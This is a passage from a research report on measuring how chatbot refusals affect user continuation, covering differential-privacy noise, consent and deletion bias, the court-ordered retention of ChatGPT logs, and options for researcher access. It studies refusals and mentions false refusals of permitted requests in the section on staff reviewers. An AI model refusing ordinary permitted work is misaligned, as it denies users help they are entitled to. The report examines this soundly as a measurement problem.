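Splitting the refusals into 100 equally common types leaves about 59 in each. The noise in each count stays at 141, because all 100 of one user's conversations might be of the same type. This gives each type's rate an error of 238 percentage points, which makes it useless, since a rate can only run from 0% to 100%. Adding the 100 noisy counts back together doesn't help, because their errors combine to √100 × 141 = 1,410, or about 24 percentage points. This is ten times the noise in a single overall count.

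Finer adjustment therefore conflicts with stronger privacy when an analyst has to work from published counts. The conflict is milder if the operator does the adjustment and adds noise only to the final estimate. In Kireyev's doubly robust formula, an answered conversation with propensity score e is weighted by e ÷ (1 − e). If the operator excludes conversations with scores above 0.9, none can change the sum by more than 9. With one conversation per user, the noise is √2 × 9 = 12.7, or 0.2 points over 5,943 refusals. Allowing scores up to 0.99 permits weights of 99 and brings the noise back to 2.4 points. Excluding prompts that the model almost always refuses therefore helps both privacy and precision.

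This calculation treats the formula's two prediction models as fixed, but each user's data also influences them slightly. The operator would therefore have to train the models on public conversations or add noise to the training as well.

Limiting how many conversations each user contributes reduces the noise but changes whose reactions the estimate describes. For example, suppose 500 people each get one refusal and five others get 100 each. A refusal lowers continuation by 10 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second. The average drop is 6 points over all 1,000 refusals, but 9.9 points if each person contributes only one conversation. The operator also needs user identifiers to enforce the limit. Without them, the operator can protect single conversations but can't guarantee protection for a person who appears many times.

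Every additional result uses up some of the privacy allowance. If an operator splits a total ε of 1 equally among four estimates from the same conversations, each gets 0.25 and has four times as much noise as it would with the full allowance. Kireyev's comparison of four methods was useful for checking the results, but under this rule it would make each estimate noisier.

### Consent and deletion

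Users' expectations limit what operators can reasonably share. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82% called their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Each user rated 30 scenarios in which someone shared their conversations, from 0 (inappropriate) to 100 (appropriate).

The average approval rating for sharing conversations was 37.6. Sharing them without telling the user lowered the rating by about 4 points, leaving in personal details lowered it by 2, and not anonymizing them lowered it by 1.4. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a university researcher or an insurance company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. Researchers therefore can't assume that users will approve because the purpose is worthy. Even when a hospital asked for consent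 and removed all identifying information, the estimated rating was about 41, which is on the disapproving side of the scale.

Asking for consent is fairer to users, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. People who discuss illegal or embarrassing subjects are presumably less likely to agree, and chatbots probably refuse their requests more often.

Deletion can bias an estimate even when every user has agreed to the use of their conversations. Suppose 1,000 users get a refusal and 300 of them continue, while another 1,000 get an answer and 400 continue. Later, 30% of the users who left after a refusal delete their conversations, as do 10% of all other users. The log then holds 270 refused conversations that continued and 490 that didn't, so the continuation rate after refusals appears to be 35.5% instead of 30%. The rate after answers is still 40%, so the apparent drop in continuation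 from refusing is 4.5 percentage points instead of 10.

Deleting old conversations also makes delayed effects harder to study. One solution is for operators to record a few labels before they delete the text, such as whether the model refused and whether the user returned within a month.

### The court orders on ChatGPT logs

Courts can override an operator's usual data retention rules, as happened in a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times and others against OpenAI. On May 13, 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve potentially relevant output, including temporary chats and output served to paying developers that it had previously kept for 30 days (Willison, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). That obligation has since ended. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* states that the company fought the demand and restored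 users' control over their chats.

ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the plaintiffs suing OpenAI asked for 120 million chat logs. They accepted its offer of 20 million with personal information removed, but reserved the right to ask for more. OpenAI had drawn the sample at random from December 2022 to November 2024, and later objected to handing over all of it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that a district court upheld the order to produce the full sample on January 5, 2026, and OpenAI complied. In March, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

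In July 2026, the news organizations asked the court to penalize OpenAI, which they accused of deleting conversation logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, that the 20 million conversations allegedly contained so many redactions that the court called them unusable. If so, the lawyers had the same problem as researchers, since removing enough text to protect people can also remove what the reader needs. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, as of November 2, 2026, the judge had not yet ruled on whether the case could be decided without a trial.

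A court may demand any log that exists, which gives operators a reason to keep less data but doesn't give researchers access to the conversations. The best logs for estimating the effects of refusals contain full inputs, linked conversations and stored alternative replies, so they are also the most revealing if someone else obtains them.

### Who can read a conversation

Operators let some staff read conversations for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when the company detects plans to harm others in a conversation, it sends the conversation to a small team that can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the volume of disturbing messages.

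These reviewers could label refusals accurately, but the conversations they see are a poor sample for research. Automated systems select conversations that look dangerous, so the sample includes few false refusals and none of the dangerous conversations that the systems missed. Correcting a model's labels requires a random sample, and letting staff read ordinary users' conversations intrudes on those users' privacy, even with the names removed.

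### Ways to give researchers access

Analysis inside the company loses the least information. Employees can use complete prompts, linked accounts and exact times, and publish only the final estimates. But outsiders have to trust the company's choices about labels, exclusions and which results to publish. Anthropic's pilot reduced this problem by letting outside teams choose the questions and publish unwelcome findings, but the teams received only grouped results, and the process was slow and labor-intensive. For a study of refusals, outsiders could write the full analysis in advance, test it on WildChat and have the company run it unchanged.

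Secure access lets outsiders work with the conversations themselves on a system that prevents copying. Zaman and Garimella recommend such systems, along with contracts that forbid identifying or profiling users. In the copyright case, OpenAI gave the plaintiffs' side access to 20 million conversations under controls on copying and printing, so this kind of access is technically possible. With it, researchers could check labels and look for confounders that the company had missed. But each additional reader intrudes on users' privacy, and users who accepted a company's terms may not have expected outsiders to read their conversations.

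Donated histories come with clear consent, and researchers can collect them without the operator's cooperation. Because each history covers many conversations, it can also show whether someone who got a refusal tried again in a new chat, and researchers can ask the donor how they felt about the refusal. But these datasets include few people. Zaman and Garimella's 1.24 million messages come from about a thousand donors, so an estimate of how refusals affect users would be much less precise than one might expect from the number of messages. Donors may also be less concerned about privacy than most users, and they can delete embarrassing conversations before donating.

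An operator can also release labels without the text of the conversations. Kireyev's main formula uses only four values for each conversation: whether the model refused, whether the user continued, the estimated probability of a refusal, and the predicted chance of continuing after an answer. With these and a random code for each user, outsiders could recompute the estimate, exclude extreme cases and cluster by user. Adding the month would let them check for changes over time. A yes-or-no label for whether the user sent a similar prompt within ten minutes would let them identify restarts without seeing exact times.

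Such a release shouldn't include the embeddings, because anyone who suspects that a colleague sent a particular prompt could compute its embedding and look for a match. But without the text or the embeddings, outsiders can't tell whether the labels are right or whether the predictions leave out a confounder. The operator could let a few researchers check both under secure access. It could then release the four numbers more widely, after testing whether the user codes make anyone identifiable.
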